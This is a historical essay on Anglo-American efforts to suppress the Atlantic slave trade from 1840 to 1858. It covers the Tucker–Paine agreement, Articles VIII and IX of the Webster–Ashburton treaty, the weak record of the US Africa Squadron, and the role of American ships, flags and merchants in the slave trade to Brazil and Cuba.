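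### The Tucker–Paine agreement

Lieutenant John Paine, who commanded the American schooner *Grampus*, and Commander William Tucker of the *Wolverine*, the senior British officer off West Africa, had already tried a bolder plan in March 1840. Paine later explained that slavers very commonly carried two sets of papers. A captain could show American papers to a British officer and Spanish ones to an American, and neither officer could detain his ship.

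On 11 March, at Sierra Leone, the two men signed an agreement, printed in Webster's *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848). Each would detain any ship under American colours that he found "fully equipped for and engaged in the slave trade". If the ship proved to be American, they would hand it over to the *Grampus* or another American warship, and if it proved to be Spanish, Portuguese, Brazilian or English, to a British one.

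The agreement dealt with the double papers by letting whichever officer arrived first hold the ship until someone established its nationality. But it also let a British officer detain American ships, which no treaty allowed. The introduction to Webster's papers misleadingly calls the arrangement a reciprocal right of search, though it covered only ships under American colours. Paine could already seize American slavers, so most of the new power went to Tucker. The agreement's closing words limited it to what each country's laws and treaties permitted, which, read strictly, removed much of that power.

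Paine sent a copy of his arrangement with Tucker to Washington. James Paulding, the navy secretary, answered on 4 June that Paine had no authority to give a British officer "the right to seize vessels under American colors", and that doing so went against well-known American policy. He told Paine to inform Tucker that the arrangement was void. But he authorised Paine to cruise with any British warship hunting slavers.

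Paine was slow to pass on Paulding's decision. He wrote to Tucker in April 1841 but kept the letter, hoping to meet him, and sent it to Tucker's successor only in June. British officers may therefore have believed for a year after the decision that they had an American officer's consent to detain some American ships. The introduction to Webster's papers says the agreement only added to the trouble while it lasted, but does not name any ship that suffered.

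### Ashburton in Washington

In April 1842 Lord Ashburton arrived in Washington to settle the main disputes between Britain and the United States, including the border between Maine and Canada. Lord Aberdeen had deliberately chosen someone who was not a professional diplomat. Ashburton had friendly connections in America and had met Daniel Webster, the secretary of state, in England. Before Ashburton arrived, Aberdeen admitted that British officers had wrongly detained the American ships *Tigris* and *Seamew*, and offered to compensate the owners.

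According to *Chained to History*, Ashburton did not expect the Americans to concede a useful right of search, so he asked what they would offer instead. Webster consulted Paine and Captain Charles Bell, who had also served off Africa. Among other things, he asked whether warships of different nations should cruise together, so that one or the other would always have the right to search a suspicious ship.

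Bell and Paine's reply of 10 May shows how hard the coast was to police. The slave trade to Cuba, Puerto Rico and Brazil drew on about 3,000 miles of coastline. Traders kept captives ready in barracoons, thatched prisons that at some stations held several thousand people. Bell and Paine knew of slave ships that had arrived in the evening, unloaded their goods, taken all their captives aboard and sailed with the land breeze the next morning.

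They advised the two navies to cruise "in couples, one of each nation". They wanted the American share to be fifteen vessels: a large sloop-of-war, a steamer, two brigs or schooners of eight or ten guns, ten small schooners of four guns each, and a store-ship. They thought the steamer essential because the coast had light winds and long calms, in which a steamer making six miles an hour could catch the fastest sailing ship. They believed that with such a force the United States could, in three years, do most of the work of suppressing the slave trade.

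Webster also wanted Britain to give up impressment. *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty*, an annotated edition of the text, prints Ashburton's letters home about this. In May Ashburton asked permission to state in a note that Britain would not take sailors from American merchant ships on the high seas in a future war. In return, the United States would keep British subjects out of its merchant service until they had lived in the country for five years. He argued that Britain could never resume impressment anyway, because the first attempt would start a war.

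Aberdeen refused because he thought that even a limited promise would amount to renouncing the Crown's right to the service of its subjects wherever they were. Ashburton replied that British negotiators had been ready to make similar concessions in 1803 and 1818, and that nobody had then thought a great principle was at stake. On 8 August Webster wrote that the United States would not allow impressment from its ships in future. Ashburton answered that the practice had wholly ceased since the peace.

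The note Ashburton proposed might have removed the most popular American objection to a search treaty, but southerners would still have feared for slavery.

### Articles VIII and IX

Webster and Ashburton signed the treaty on 9 August 1842. In Article VIII each country promised to keep a squadron off Africa with at least eighty guns in total. The squadrons would be "independent of each other" and would enforce each country's laws "separately and respectively". The two governments would order their officers to consult each other and act together when the need arose, and would exchange copies of these orders. The article was to last five years, and then until either side wished to end it.

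The treaty's article on joint cruising does not mention search or visit, and it does not require the ships to sail in pairs. *Chained to History* traces the article to the Tucker–Paine agreement, but it is closer to the letter in which Paulding cancelled that agreement. In it, Paulding forbade Paine to let British officers detain American ships but allowed him to cruise with the British. The treaty offered Britain cooperation on the same terms.

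When warships did cruise together, the plan could work well. If an American and a British captain met a slaver under American colours, the American could board it. If the ship was American, he could send it home for trial. If it was Spanish, the British captain could take it under Britain's treaty with Spain. The slaver's master gained nothing from a second set of papers, because one of the two captains had power over his ship whichever set he produced. But a British captain who met the same slaver alone had no more power over it than before the treaty.

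The figure of eighty guns may have come from Bell and Paine's list. Their twelve smaller warships would have carried 56 to 60 guns, and a large sloop roughly another twenty. But the number of guns was a poor measure of a squadron's ability to catch slavers, which seldom fought warships. Finding them along 3,000 miles of coast was the difficulty, and this took many small vessels, whereas a government could meet the treaty's requirement with a few large ones.

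Article IX dealt with the demand for slaves. The two governments agreed that "the fraudulent use of flags" made it easy to avoid cruisers, and that the trade might continue for a long time unless all the slave markets closed. But they promised only to join in "all becoming representations and remonstrances" to any state that allowed such markets. In the late 1850s the British minister asked for American pressure on Spain over Cuba. Lewis Cass, by then secretary of state, answered that his government would protest whenever it thought a protest would help, and that Britain had more influence in Madrid.

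### Disputed readings, 1842–1845

The treaty left open whether a British officer could still board a ship under American colours to check its flag, and critics noticed immediately. Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri opposed sending an American squadron to such an unhealthy coast, unless the government thought it "meritorious to destroy the whites" out of love for black people. Carlisle notes that Benton also accused Webster of giving in to Britain.

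Cass, still minister in Paris, made a better argument. In October 1842 he wrote to Webster that Britain should have renounced its claim before the United States signed anything. As things stood, he said, each side kept its claims in full and could do whatever it could have done before. Webster replied that a declaration against searching American ships would have been as out of place in the treaty as one against "the right of sacking our towns in time of peace". *Chained to History* judges that Webster clearly won this exchange. His answer was wittier, but Cass was right that the treaty left Britain's claim standing. Nobody in London claimed a right to sack American towns, whereas two successive foreign secretaries had claimed a right to visit American ships.

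President Tyler denied that Article VIII conceded the right of search. Carlisle writes that the British took it as such a concession, but this is doubtful, since Aberdeen and Peel claimed only the right of visit and thought Britain already had it.

On 28 March 1843 Webster set out the American view again in a letter for Edward Everett to read to the British foreign secretary. He also gave the letter to the newspapers to answer Benton. He denied that the treaty had conceded any right to search or visit, and predicted that cooperation between officers on the coast would end false flags. Carlisle thinks Webster was trying to have it both ways, and that it seemed to work.

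In practice the two positions differed little. The introduction to Webster's papers rejects the right of visit, but says that if a warship searched a third country's ship by a reasonable mistake and with moderation, that country's government would have no cause for offence, though the owner could expect compensation. Aberdeen had offered almost the same thing in December 1841.

Some Americans even wanted a right of visit for their own navy. Early in 1843 Horace Everett, a congressman from Vermont, proposed that the new squadron visit any vessel within a hundred leagues of Africa that its officers suspected of being an American slaver. Under this proposal, officers would sometimes have boarded foreign ships by mistake, just as British officers boarded American ones.

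Historians disagree about whether British visits stopped after 1842, but the UK Parliament's record of a Commons debate on 8 July 1845 shows that they continued. Richard Sheil asked how many American ships the navy had visited since the treaty. Peel declined to give an exact figure, but said that the number was "very considerable" and that officers had used the right in every case of reasonable suspicion. *Chained to History* is therefore wrong to state that Britain did not try to exercise the right of visit over American ships for fifteen years after the treaty.

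He then read a letter from the commander of the British brig *Heroine*, who had boarded two American ships that spring with no American warship present: the schooner *Henry*, in Mayumba Bay, and the brig *Starling*, of Beverley, Massachusetts. The commander found that both were genuinely American and left as soon as he could. Neither captain had objected. Sir Charles Napier asked whether American officers had searched any British ships. Peel knew of no case, but said he had no doubt that they would if they had grounds for suspicion.

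British officers also continued to visit ships under the American flag after 1842 and detained some of them, but protests against the visits mostly stopped. Carlisle cites W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote a history of the slave trade's suppression in 1896, on a federal investigation in 1850 into ten such detentions. Nine of the ships proved to be slavers. Du Bois suggested that congressmen stopped complaining because such cases exposed so much American guilt.

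### The *Spitfire*

Peel's other letter described a case of joint cruising that worked as its designers had intended. In March 1845 the American sloop *Truxtun*, under Commander Bruce, and the British steamer *Ardent*, under Commander Russell, went after slavers in the Rio Pongas, a river north of Sierra Leone. They surprised two schooners in what the British commodore called "one of their inner haunts". The *Ardent*'s boats seized the one under Spanish colours, and at the same moment the *Truxtun*'s officers took the *Spitfire* of New Orleans, which was flying the American flag.

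Neither commander alone could lawfully have seized both ships. Russell had treaty powers over the Spanish schooner, but without Bruce he would have had to leave the *Spitfire* once he saw that it was American. Bruce had no authority over the Spanish schooner. Because Russell and Bruce arrived together, neither slave ship could have escaped by changing its flag.

The *Spitfire* was still collecting captives when Bruce seized it. It had brought tobacco from New Orleans. An American who lived on the river acted as a broker between visiting slavers and local sellers. According to newspaper reports, the ship carried 4,000 gallons of water and 1,700 gallons of rice, enough to take 400 people to Cuba. One witness put the price of a captive at about $20 on the river, compared with $300 to $400 in Cuba.

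Bruce sent the ship to Boston, where a jury convicted its captain, Peter Flowery, that June. The case qualifies Carlisle's statement that American warships could detain a slaver only if it had captives aboard. The United States had no equipment clause, but after the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Morris*, an American officer could seize an empty slaver if it was American and he could prove that the voyage was for slaving.

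This power mattered because many slavers gave up their American colours before the voyage back. After that the American squadron could do nothing, so the period before loading was often the only time an American officer could act.

Commodore Jones, who reported the capture to the Admiralty, wrote that it led him to hope for "a degree of future co-operation". The remark suggests that he had seen little cooperation in the two years since the American squadron arrived.

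### The Africa Squadron to 1857

British officials had expected more. In the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1842*, the commissioners hoped that an efficient American squadron would deprive slave traders of all protection from the American flag.

Abel Upshur, the navy secretary who formed the squadron, was a Virginian slaveholder and a committed defender of slavery. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-Slave Trade Patrols* lists the ships he gave the squadron's first commander, Matthew Perry, in 1843: the frigate *Macedonian*, the sloops *Saratoga* and *Decatur*, and the schooner *Porpoise*. Because a frigate carried many guns, four ships could meet the number of guns the treaty required. But these four, none of them a steamer, could watch far fewer places than the fifteen vessels that Bell and Paine had requested.

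Upshur told Perry that his main duty was to protect American commerce and that suppressing the slave trade came second. This is hard to reconcile with Article VIII, which the two governments had agreed to in order to suppress that trade. American merchants did need some protection. Bell and Paine had complained that British traders made exclusive agreements with African rulers, and that armed British merchant ships, supported by the British navy, then obstructed American competitors. Still, Upshur's ranking of the two duties showed the government's priorities to anyone who later read the instructions. Don Fehrenbacher, whom *Chained to History* quotes, calls American policy in these years "essentially gestural" and thinks its chief aim was to shield American trade from British interference.

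The location of the squadron's supply base did even more harm. The base was at Porto Praya in the Cape Verde Islands, about 2,500 nautical miles from the slaving ports of the Bight of Biafra and farther still from those to the south. A ship sent to patrol off the Congo spent much of its time sailing there and back. Bell and Paine had told the government in 1842 that the trade was declining in the north and was very large from the Bight of Benin down to Benguela, in present-day Angola. The British commissioners thought that direct shipments from the coast between Sierra Leone and the Gambia had almost stopped. The navy did not move the base south, to Luanda, until 1859.

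From 1843 to the end of 1857 the squadron captured 18 ships, or about one every ten months. Perry's ships took two in two years, and a court in New Orleans acquitted the first of them, the *Uncas*. The best year was 1845, with five captures. The government withdrew some ships for the war with Mexico, and the squadron captured nothing between April 1847 and April 1850. It also captured nothing for more than three years after March 1854. Ten of the 18 captures were around the Congo, at Cabinda or at Ambriz, far from the base, which again suggests that the ships were in the wrong place most of the time.

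Carlisle gives a higher total for 1840 to 1856, with at least 15 slavers condemned and another 13 destroyed at sea, which is still fewer than two a year. His count, however, includes ships taken by other American government vessels.

The Royal Navy took several hundred slavers over the same period. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the British had many more ships on the coast and treaty powers over several flags, while American officers could seize only American ships. But British officers could not seize slavers under American colours, so that work fell to the Americans alone. American ships were also common in the trade to Brazil in these years.

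The officers were probably not to blame. Brady finds that southern captains made at least as many captures as northern ones, and blames the politicians above them. In June 1847 Palmerston, back at the Foreign Office, also excused the American naval officers and said only their government could correct the problem.

### Judging the compromise

Article VIII worked well as diplomacy. In 1841 the boardings were adding to talk of war. After 1842 American ministers in London seldom raised them, although British officers still boarded American ships. The introduction to Webster's papers praises the article for leaving "the metaphysics of the question" alone and offering a practical solution. Neither government had to admit that it had been wrong, and Britain obtained a permanent American squadron where American warships had made only occasional visits.

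It is less certain how much of the calm was due to the article. The same treaty settled the Maine border dispute, which had been the most likely cause of war. Carlisle gives most weight to the replacement of Palmerston and Stevenson by Aberdeen and Everett, and adds that the American press turned to Texas, Mexico and the gold rush. The Admiralty's more careful orders of 1844 must also have helped. The dispute over search returned in 1857 and 1858, when Palmerston was prime minister and Cass was secretary of state. The treaty was still in force, so its wording alone cannot explain the earlier calm.

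The case that joint cruising failed as policing is stronger. A partial defence is that the American government never really tried the plan before the late 1850s. Captures rose sharply under the same article once the government sent steamers and moved the base south, as part of the larger naval effort of 1859 and 1860. From 1858 to the middle of 1861 the squadron took another 18 ships, as many as in its first fifteen years. This suggests that Perry and his successors could have caught many more slavers with better ships and a nearer base.

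The plan also had a weakness that more American ships would have reduced but not removed. Joint cruising worked only when an American warship was close enough to act, and the British had far more ships on the coast than the Americans had to pair with them. Only the American government could send more. If it sent too few, or ordered them to protect merchants first, British officers had no lawful way to make up the difference. Under Article VIII, Britain could only complain, or end the agreement after five years and lose the American squadron altogether.

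## American ships in the slave trade to Brazil in the 1840s

Brazil received most of the captives who crossed the Atlantic in the 1840s. Marques estimates that slavers landed about 374,000 people in Bahia and in the south-east around Rio de Janeiro, 72 per cent of the decade's total for the Americas. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831, but coffee planters wanted the captives and the government seldom interfered. The main danger to a slaver was again the British navy, which could seize Brazilian ships under a treaty until 1845 and then under an act of Parliament that Brazil never accepted. Portuguese and Brazilian merchants controlled the business. Americans seldom owned a share in the captives, but they sold these merchants ships, freight services and the use of the American flag.

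### What American ships did

Selling a ship was the simplest of these services and was usually lawful. An American could sell to anyone in Rio, and the buyer then sailed under his own flag. George Gordon, the US consul there from 1843 to 1846, counted 80 American ships sold in the port between 1840 and early 1846, and believed that 44 of them had gone into the slave trade.

Slave traders also chartered American ships as auxiliaries. An auxiliary took goods to Africa to pay for captives, sometimes along with shackles and other equipment, and came back empty. Some also brought home the American crews of ships that had changed hands on the African coast.

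Lieutenant Matson of the British warship *Waterwitch* boarded an auxiliary called the *John A. Robb* off Africa. Its cargo belonged to Manoel Pinto da Fonseca, who became Rio's leading slave trader. The captain, a German who spoke poor English, admitted that everyone must know what Fonseca's goods were for, but he believed American ships could carry anything except slaves. A crewman offered to show Matson where the shackles were, but Matson ignored the offer. He later wrote that he could not have interfered even if the ship had been "full of slaves", unless he could prove it had no right to the American flag.

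Of the services Americans provided to slave traders, keeping a slave ship under the American flag until its captives were aboard was the riskiest, because of the piracy act of 1820. Cornelius Driscoll, master of the *Hope*, said in a Rio bar that he had done this. He had sold the ship at Cabinda, north of the Congo, and was moving his crew to another American ship while 600 captives went aboard the *Hope*. When a British cruiser approached, he returned to the *Hope* with his American papers to protect it.

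### How much of the trade depended on the flag

The American share of the trade was large or small depending on which of these services one counts. Marques gives figures for each:

| What he counted | American share |
|---|---|
| Slaving voyages to Brazil in American-built ships, 1831–1850 | 58.2% |
| Departures from Rio to Africa under the American flag, 1840–1849 | 27.3% |
| Captives landed in south-east Brazil under the American flag, 1840–1849 | about 12% |

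The first figure is an extrapolation. Marques took the voyages with a record of where the ship was built, many of them by ships the navy captured and sent to mixed commissions. He applied the proportions to all 1,789 voyages he estimates for those twenty years, which gives 1,042 in American-built ships. Captured ships may not have been typical. If American ships were as fast as their buyers believed, the navy would have caught fewer of them, and the true share would be higher.

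The second figure comes from customs records that British consuls copied. It includes both slavers and auxiliaries, so it is an upper limit for either. Arrival records help to separate the two, because a slaver landed its captives on a quiet beach and often went unrecorded at the port, while an auxiliary could sail openly into the harbour. Of 127 Brazilian ships that left Rio for Africa, only 43 appear among the arrivals, compared with 73 of 94 American ones. In Bahia, traders preferred to use Sardinian ships as auxiliaries.

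For the third figure, Marques used a database of slaving voyages. The American share of captives landed in the south-east rose from 7 per cent in 1840–1844 to almost 15 per cent in 1845–1849, as the Portuguese flag nearly disappeared. In Bahia he finds only two landings under the American flag in the decade. Many slavers threw away their flags and papers before the voyage home, which the database does not record, so even 12 per cent may overstate the share landed by ships that still claimed to be American when they reached Brazil.

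David Tod, the American minister in Rio, gave a much higher figure. In a dispatch of January 1850, printed in the Religious Society of Friends' *An exposition of the African slave trade* (1851), he wrote that Brazil imported 50,000 Africans a year and that half of them came through facilities "directly and indirectly afforded by the American flag". His total was about right, since Marques's figures for 1845–1849 average about 49,000 a year. His estimate of half is plausible only if "indirectly" covers auxiliary vessels and American-built ships that had passed to foreign owners. The historian Seymour Drescher, whom Marques criticises, took Tod to mean that half the captives were carried under the American flag itself, which is far too many.

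In *O envolvimento dos Estados Unidos no comércio transatlântico de escravos*, Graden (2007) concludes from consuls' lists that at least 110 American ships that left Rio between January 1840 and September 1849 carried captives to Brazil. This figure also seems too high. Gorham Parks, Gordon's successor as consul, listed 93 departures for Africa and wrote that in all but five cases the owners had sold the ships or sent them there to fetch slaves. That description includes ships that changed flags before loading captives. Parks also listed some ships more than once. The schooner *Morris* left Rio for Africa four times in just over a year, still under its American name, so it was more likely an auxiliary than a slaver.

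### Fonseca and Maxwell, Wright & Co.

Fonseca was Portuguese and had started as a clerk in a Rio merchant house. He began organising slaving voyages in the late 1830s, and by Marques's count he was responsible for 36 per cent of the trade from 1845 to 1851. The Brazilian foreign minister said that Fonseca and other slave dealers went to Court and that they "sit at the tables of the wealthiest and most respectable citizens".

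Fonseca used the American flag more than any other trader in Brazil, but did not depend on it. Marques found evidence of 43 voyages that Fonseca and his brother Joaquim organised. Nine were under the American flag, eleven under the Brazilian and two under the Portuguese. The other 21 had no flag.

In the early 1840s he got most of his American ships through established merchants. The most important was Maxwell, Wright & Co., a British and American house that sold 17 of the 44 ships on Gordon's list of those used in the slave trade. James Birckhead, an American merchant, sold another five. A British broker, Carter Thomas Weetman, arranged many of the charters. By the mid-1840s Maxwell, Wright was also the largest exporter of Brazilian coffee to the United States. Many of the captives were sent to the coffee plantations inland from Rio, so the firm profited from selling ships used in the slave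 trade and from exporting coffee that the captives grew.

The merchants could argue that all this was lawful. George Slacum, Gordon's predecessor, recalled that one of them asked him whether an American could sell a ship in Rio for delivery on the African coast. Slacum said he would seize any such ship if he could prove the sale. The merchant answered that "the question is yet an unsettled one". He had some legal support, because in the *Catharine* case two years earlier Justice Thompson had said that a genuine sale with delivery in Africa was legal. The American minister, William Hunter, also saw nothing wrong with selling ships to slave traders.

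In 1841 and 1842 Slacum asked Washington to forbid American ships to sail to Africa from any foreign port, and to make it a felony to sell one on the African coast or for delivery there. With either law, prosecutors would not have had to prove what a seller knew about the buyer's plans.

### Henry Wise's campaign

Henry Wise, a Virginia slaveholder and future governor of the state, became American minister to Brazil in 1844. He opposed the slave trade to that country more energetically than any other American diplomat. He disliked seeing northern merchants profit from it while their neighbours denounced southern slavery, and he enjoyed pointing out that the ships came from the same places as the people who refused to eat slave-grown sugar.

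He also thought that suppressing the trade would help slaveholders. In February 1845 he told a Brazilian minister that suppression would take away Britain's excuse for searching ships and was "the best defence of the lawful slavery already existing" in their two countries.

In December 1844 the firm Maxwell, Wright asked Wise whether its business was legal. He replied that chartering ships or selling them for delivery in Africa was innocent in itself but became a crime "if coupled with an unlawful intent". Since nearly all trade between Brazil and Africa served the slave trade, he argued, a merchant could hardly claim not to know what his ship was for. He promised to help arrest anyone when there were probable grounds, "without respect to persons". Maxwell, Wright stopped sending ships to Africa, and Weetman's firm had also left the business by 1845.

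Wise and Gordon had several captains and crews arrested and sent to the United States for trial. Jason Pendleton, captain of the *Montevideo*, received a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and his mate six months and a $500 fine. Gilbert Smith, captain of the *Sea Eagle*, then advised another American captain, Lovett, not to sell his ship on the coast at any price. Lovett promised not to, but a Charles Lovett, whom Marques identifies as the same man, was later among the captains buying ships for the trade.

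Early in 1845 Wise and Gordon arranged the seizure of the *Porpoise*, one of Fonseca's auxiliaries, in Brazilian waters. Brazil protested angrily. Wise had acted on the view that the American flag gave his government authority over a ship inside another country's territory. John Quincy Adams approved of Wise's attack on the trade but called this view a "spurious doctrine". James Buchanan, the secretary of state, praised Wise's motives but told him that the president could not approve what he had done.

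### Proving intent

Most of the captains whom Wise and Gordon sent home went free. Driscoll got bail in New York and returned to Rio, where he boasted that he could get anyone off for $1,000. President James Polk pardoned Pendleton and his mate in 1846. (Graden is therefore mistaken in saying that Pendleton escaped conviction.)

Prosecutors usually had to show that an accused man knew a ship would be used as a slaver. A captain could say that he had carried ordinary goods, or had sold his ship to a buyer whose plans did not concern him. His employer, who had stayed in Rio, was even harder to reach. In 1844 Wise complained to Washington that the law punished "poor ignorant officers and crews" and left the owners and agents almost untouched.

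It was easier to confiscate a ship than to convict its captain. When the American squadron sent the *Panther* to Charleston in 1845, the court condemned the ship but acquitted its captain, Joshua Clapp. In 1848 Judge Samuel Betts of New York condemned the *Laurens*, which had sailed from Rio with an unusual number of water casks but no other direct evidence of slaving. The charterer had paid twice the normal rate, and most of the crew were foreigners although American sailors were available. Betts inferred that the owners wanted a crew for work that Americans could not legally do.

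The decision worried slave traders, and the British minister in Rio reported that many American dealers were giving up selling ships for the trade. If other judges had followed Betts, owners could have lost their ships even when nobody confessed. But one successful voyage could pay for several ships, so losing one mattered less to a trader.

### Captains with sea letters

After the firm Maxwell, Wright withdrew, a few American captains took its place. They bought ships in their own names with money from slave traders. Each captain then asked the consul for a sea letter, a temporary certificate of American ownership for a ship bought abroad. The letter allowed a ship that a Brazilian had paid for to sail to Africa as an American ship.

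Parks questioned the applicants before he issued the letters. Captain Charles Rauch told him that a slave trader, Nicolau Ventura Fortuna, had paid four months' hire in advance, and that he had used the money to buy the *C.H. Rogers*. Captain David Bevans had borrowed the price of the *Brazil* from Jenkins & Co. and mortgaged the ship to the firm. If he failed to repay the loan, he had to give up the ship and sail it for wages. The money had come from José Bernardino de Sá, Fonseca's chief rival. When Bevans did not pay, Jenkins transferred the *Brazil* to a Frenchman who had become an American citizen, so the ship kept an American owner.

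Parks believed that Brazilians really owned most of the ships with sea letters. They paid the applicant about 500 milreis a ship, roughly $250, to pass the examination and lend his name. But an honest captain might also have borrowed money to buy a ship and repaid it with income from a charter. Parks sometimes refused a letter, but he needed more evidence than a loan from a slave trader.

Clapp was the busiest of these captains. He first went to sea as a common sailor on a whaling voyage, and in 1844 he sold a ship to Fonseca on the African coast. After his acquittal in Charleston he went back to Rio, and in 1848 he was advertising American ships for sale and charter in the city's main newspaper. He bought nine of the 17 ships on one consular list of American ships sold there. Birckhead sold him one, and Maxwell, Wright sold him another. The older merchants had stopped dealing directly with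 the African coast, but they still supplied ships to Clapp, who traded there.

### The voyage of the *Quincey*

In June 1851, William Anderson, a Marylander living in Rio, described one of Clapp's voyages to the American consul. Graden recounts that Clapp and his partner Frank Smith invited Anderson in 1849 to join the *Quincey*, a 213-ton American-built ship, for $50 a month and a larger sum if the voyage succeeded. Its captain, Thomas Myers, was American.

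The ship left Rio in March, stopped at Espírito Santo for repairs and firewood, and came back to load timber for slave decks, beans, flour, dried meat, sixty shackles and 300 large casks of water. On 16 April it sailed for Africa with papers from the American consul, and the crew built the slave decks on the way.

On 4 June the crew signalled to lookouts near Ambriz, in present-day Angola. A man came aboard and said that 1,400 captives were waiting a few miles inland. The crew began loading them at 4 p.m. on 8 June and had about 800 aboard when a British steamer appeared. They put the captives ashore again. A British officer came the next morning, read the ship's American papers and left.

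The *Quincey* then moved along the coast to try elsewhere. Officers from another British steamer and a French cruiser came aboard to ask why it was still there, and the first British officer visited again when it returned to Ambriz. None of them asked to see the hold. These were limited visits of the kind Aberdeen had defended, and they failed to reveal that the ship already had slave decks in place.

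On 4 July the crew decorated the ship for Independence Day and fired a salute. At four o'clock they started loading again. Canoes brought the captives out to the ship, where the crew had cut openings in the sides and hung rope ladders to get people in faster. Within an hour they had 746 aboard and put to sea. Anderson said the captives were between one and thirty years old, and included 90 to 100 women and girls and about 150 small boys. The crew kept the men below for the whole crossing.

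On 1 August the *Quincey* reached a plantation north-east of Rio, near Campos. Marques puts the number of captives landed at 742. The crew got rid of all the slaving equipment except the water casks.

Anderson valued the captives at about $18 each in Africa and $480 each in Brazil. At those prices, the captives taken aboard cost about $13,400, and the survivors sold for about $356,000. Clapp and Smith were agents who were to receive a fixed sum for each captive. Smith later said he had made $12,000 to $15,000, or about 4 per cent of the sale. Clapp and Smith had promised Anderson about $5,000, a hundred times his monthly wage. The captives belonged to a merchant house in Rio that Anderson did not name, and it presumably kept most of the rest after paying for the ship and other expenses.

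Anderson's next voyage for Clapp and Smith failed. In January 1850 a British officer boarded the *France* off Quelimane, in present-day Mozambique, and read its papers. He returned the next morning and asked the crew to open the hatches. He found the ship fitted out for captives and seized it, and Anderson threw the American papers into the sea. A court at the Cape of Good Hope condemned the ship. The officer had gone beyond a visit, but without the papers, no one could easily object that he had seized an American ship.

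By the time Anderson told his story, Smith had gone to California and Clapp had also left for the United States. Tod wrote that he finally had enough evidence to convict them both. He said that while they were in Rio, everyone was sure of their guilt but nobody would testify.

### Why enforcement was weak

Many abolitionists thought that Washington tolerated the trade because slaveholders ran the government. Polk owned slaves, and after he pardoned Pendleton, the *Oberlin Evangelist*, an antislavery paper in Ohio, called the two men "brothers". In 1851 two southern senators, Jefferson Davis and Andrew Butler, spoke against Henry Clay's proposal to consider a stronger law. The government had also been careless, and perhaps complicit, in choosing its officials. Graden reports that in 1850 it made John Gilmer its consul in Bahia, although Wise had forwarded a sailor's testimony that Gilmer had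 sold a ship knowing the buyer would use it for slaving.

But not all slaveholders wanted the trade to Brazil to continue. In 1842 John C. Calhoun, the leading defender of slavery in the Senate, supported closing the Brazilian market to African captives, partly because Brazil competed with the South in growing cotton. Wise did more against the trade than Hunter, a Rhode Islander who had held the same post earlier. The Senate approved Clay's resolution by 45 votes to 9, but it only asked a committee to look into the matter. Northern shipowners also had money at stake. Nearly all the ships whose home ports Parks recorded came from the North, and the only southern home ports were Baltimore and Key West.

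Marques puts more weight on the difficulty of policing ordinary commerce. Ships, cloth and charters were lawful to sell, and a seller could not control what a buyer did with them. Britain had the same problem. Manchester manufacturers made cloth for the African trade, and when Wise accused Liverpool merchants of supplying slave traders, they answered that they could not control goods once they had left their warehouses. Palmerston agreed that a British broker who arranged a charter to Africa committed no crime unless he knew it was for the slave trade, though he thought a man who did so for Fonseca could hardly claim ignorance. No slaveholding interest controlled the British government, so the comparison is strong evidence for Marques's view.

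That explanation is less convincing for the sea letters. The American government issued these papers and could have refused them to ships bound from Brazil to Africa without restricting what Americans sold. Slacum's proposed ban on voyages to Africa from foreign ports would have gone further, but it would have harmed honest merchants little if Wise was right that the route had hardly any lawful trade. In December 1844 Wise wrote that Congress had learned the facts only when Slacum's letters were published, and that the public still did not know them. By 1849 Congress also had the U.S. House of Representatives' *30th Congress, Second Session*, 223 pages of documents on American ships and slave traders in Brazil. The next January Tod was still asking for a law that would withdraw American ships and citizens from the trade entirely.

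The difficulty of proving intent therefore explains the acquittals better than it explains why Congress did not change the law. Slaveholders' influence probably mattered more in the American refusal to agree to a search treaty, which would have let the officers who visited the *Quincey* look below deck.

Marques doubts that such a treaty would have saved many people from being taken to Brazil, because traders would have changed flags again or sailed without one. The way the trade ended supports him. In 1850 the British navy began seizing slavers inside Brazilian waters. Brazil, close to war with Britain, passed a new law against the trade on 4 September and this time enforced it. It deported Fonseca, Sá and other leading traders, and landings almost stopped within two years, although the United States had still not agreed to mutual search.

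The Brazilian police acted without the kind of proof that American prosecutors needed. In December 1852 the American ship *Camargo* landed about 500 captives south of Rio, and the next month the police arrested George Marsden, an American broker who had handled the ship's business in port. They held him without trial until July, then deported him. The Brazilian government produced a contract from 1850 in which he had agreed to deliver another ship to a slave trader in Africa. Ferdinand Coxe, the American chargé d'affaires, accepted that Brazil could deport Marsden but objected to the long imprisonment. He wrote that handling the *Camargo* did not prove guilt, since the same thing might have happened to "any of the most respectable commercial houses in Brazil".

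## New York, Cuba and the crisis of 1858

After Brazil deported George Marsden in 1853, he went to New York and organised slaving voyages to Cuba. Several Portuguese slave traders from Brazil did the same. Cuba was now the only large market left for captives, and by 1858 most of the ships that supplied it sailed for Africa under the American flag. That spring British steamers boarded so many American ships near Cuba that some congressmen called for reprisals, and the British government gave up the right of visit it had claimed since 1841.

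Marques estimates that slavers landed about 112,000 people in Cuba in the 1850s, compared with 69,000 in the 1840s. Sugar prices were rising, and Cuba's share of the world market grew from 16 per cent in 1839 to 30 per cent in 1860. Spain had passed a criminal law against the trade in 1845, but most governors of the island would not enforce it against the planters' interests. Traders also paid large bribes. One district official reportedly took $51,000 to allow a single landing.

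Palmerston had helped to close the Brazilian slave trade by sending warships into Brazil's waters. He could not safely do the same in Cuba, because many Americans wanted the island and some Cuban planters favoured annexation by the United States as a way to keep slavery. A British attack might have given Washington a pretext to take Cuba. The British navy therefore had to stop slavers at sea, where the American flag could protect them.

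### The Portuguese traders

Some of the Portuguese tried Havana first. One of them, Antonio Severino de Avellar, said that the captain general, the Spanish governor, gave him twelve days to leave. Only men such as the planter and merchant Julián Zulueta, who had friends among the local officials, could land captives safely. But the Portuguese had trading posts in Africa, which the Cuban merchants seldom had. A British commander called the company of Manoel Basílio da Cunha Reis "the greatest slave-dealers on the Coast" and listed seven of its posts. From New York, Cunha Reis and his associates could buy American ships without a broker and sell captives to the Cubans.

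In April 1855 one of their partners in Africa wrote to order a ship for "400 packages", meaning captives. He recommended Baltimore for cheap ships and added that "the vessel is to come with the American flag".

New York also had a legal trade in African palm oil, which gave slavers better cover than they had found in Havana or Rio. American consuls in those two ports could argue that hardly any honest merchants sailed from there to Africa. Some honest merchants did sail from New York, and their ships carried many casks and called at the same places as slavers. John Albert Machado, one of the Portuguese traders, worked in both trades, and a newspaper of the 1860s wrote that he dealt in "palm oil, ivory, and negroes".

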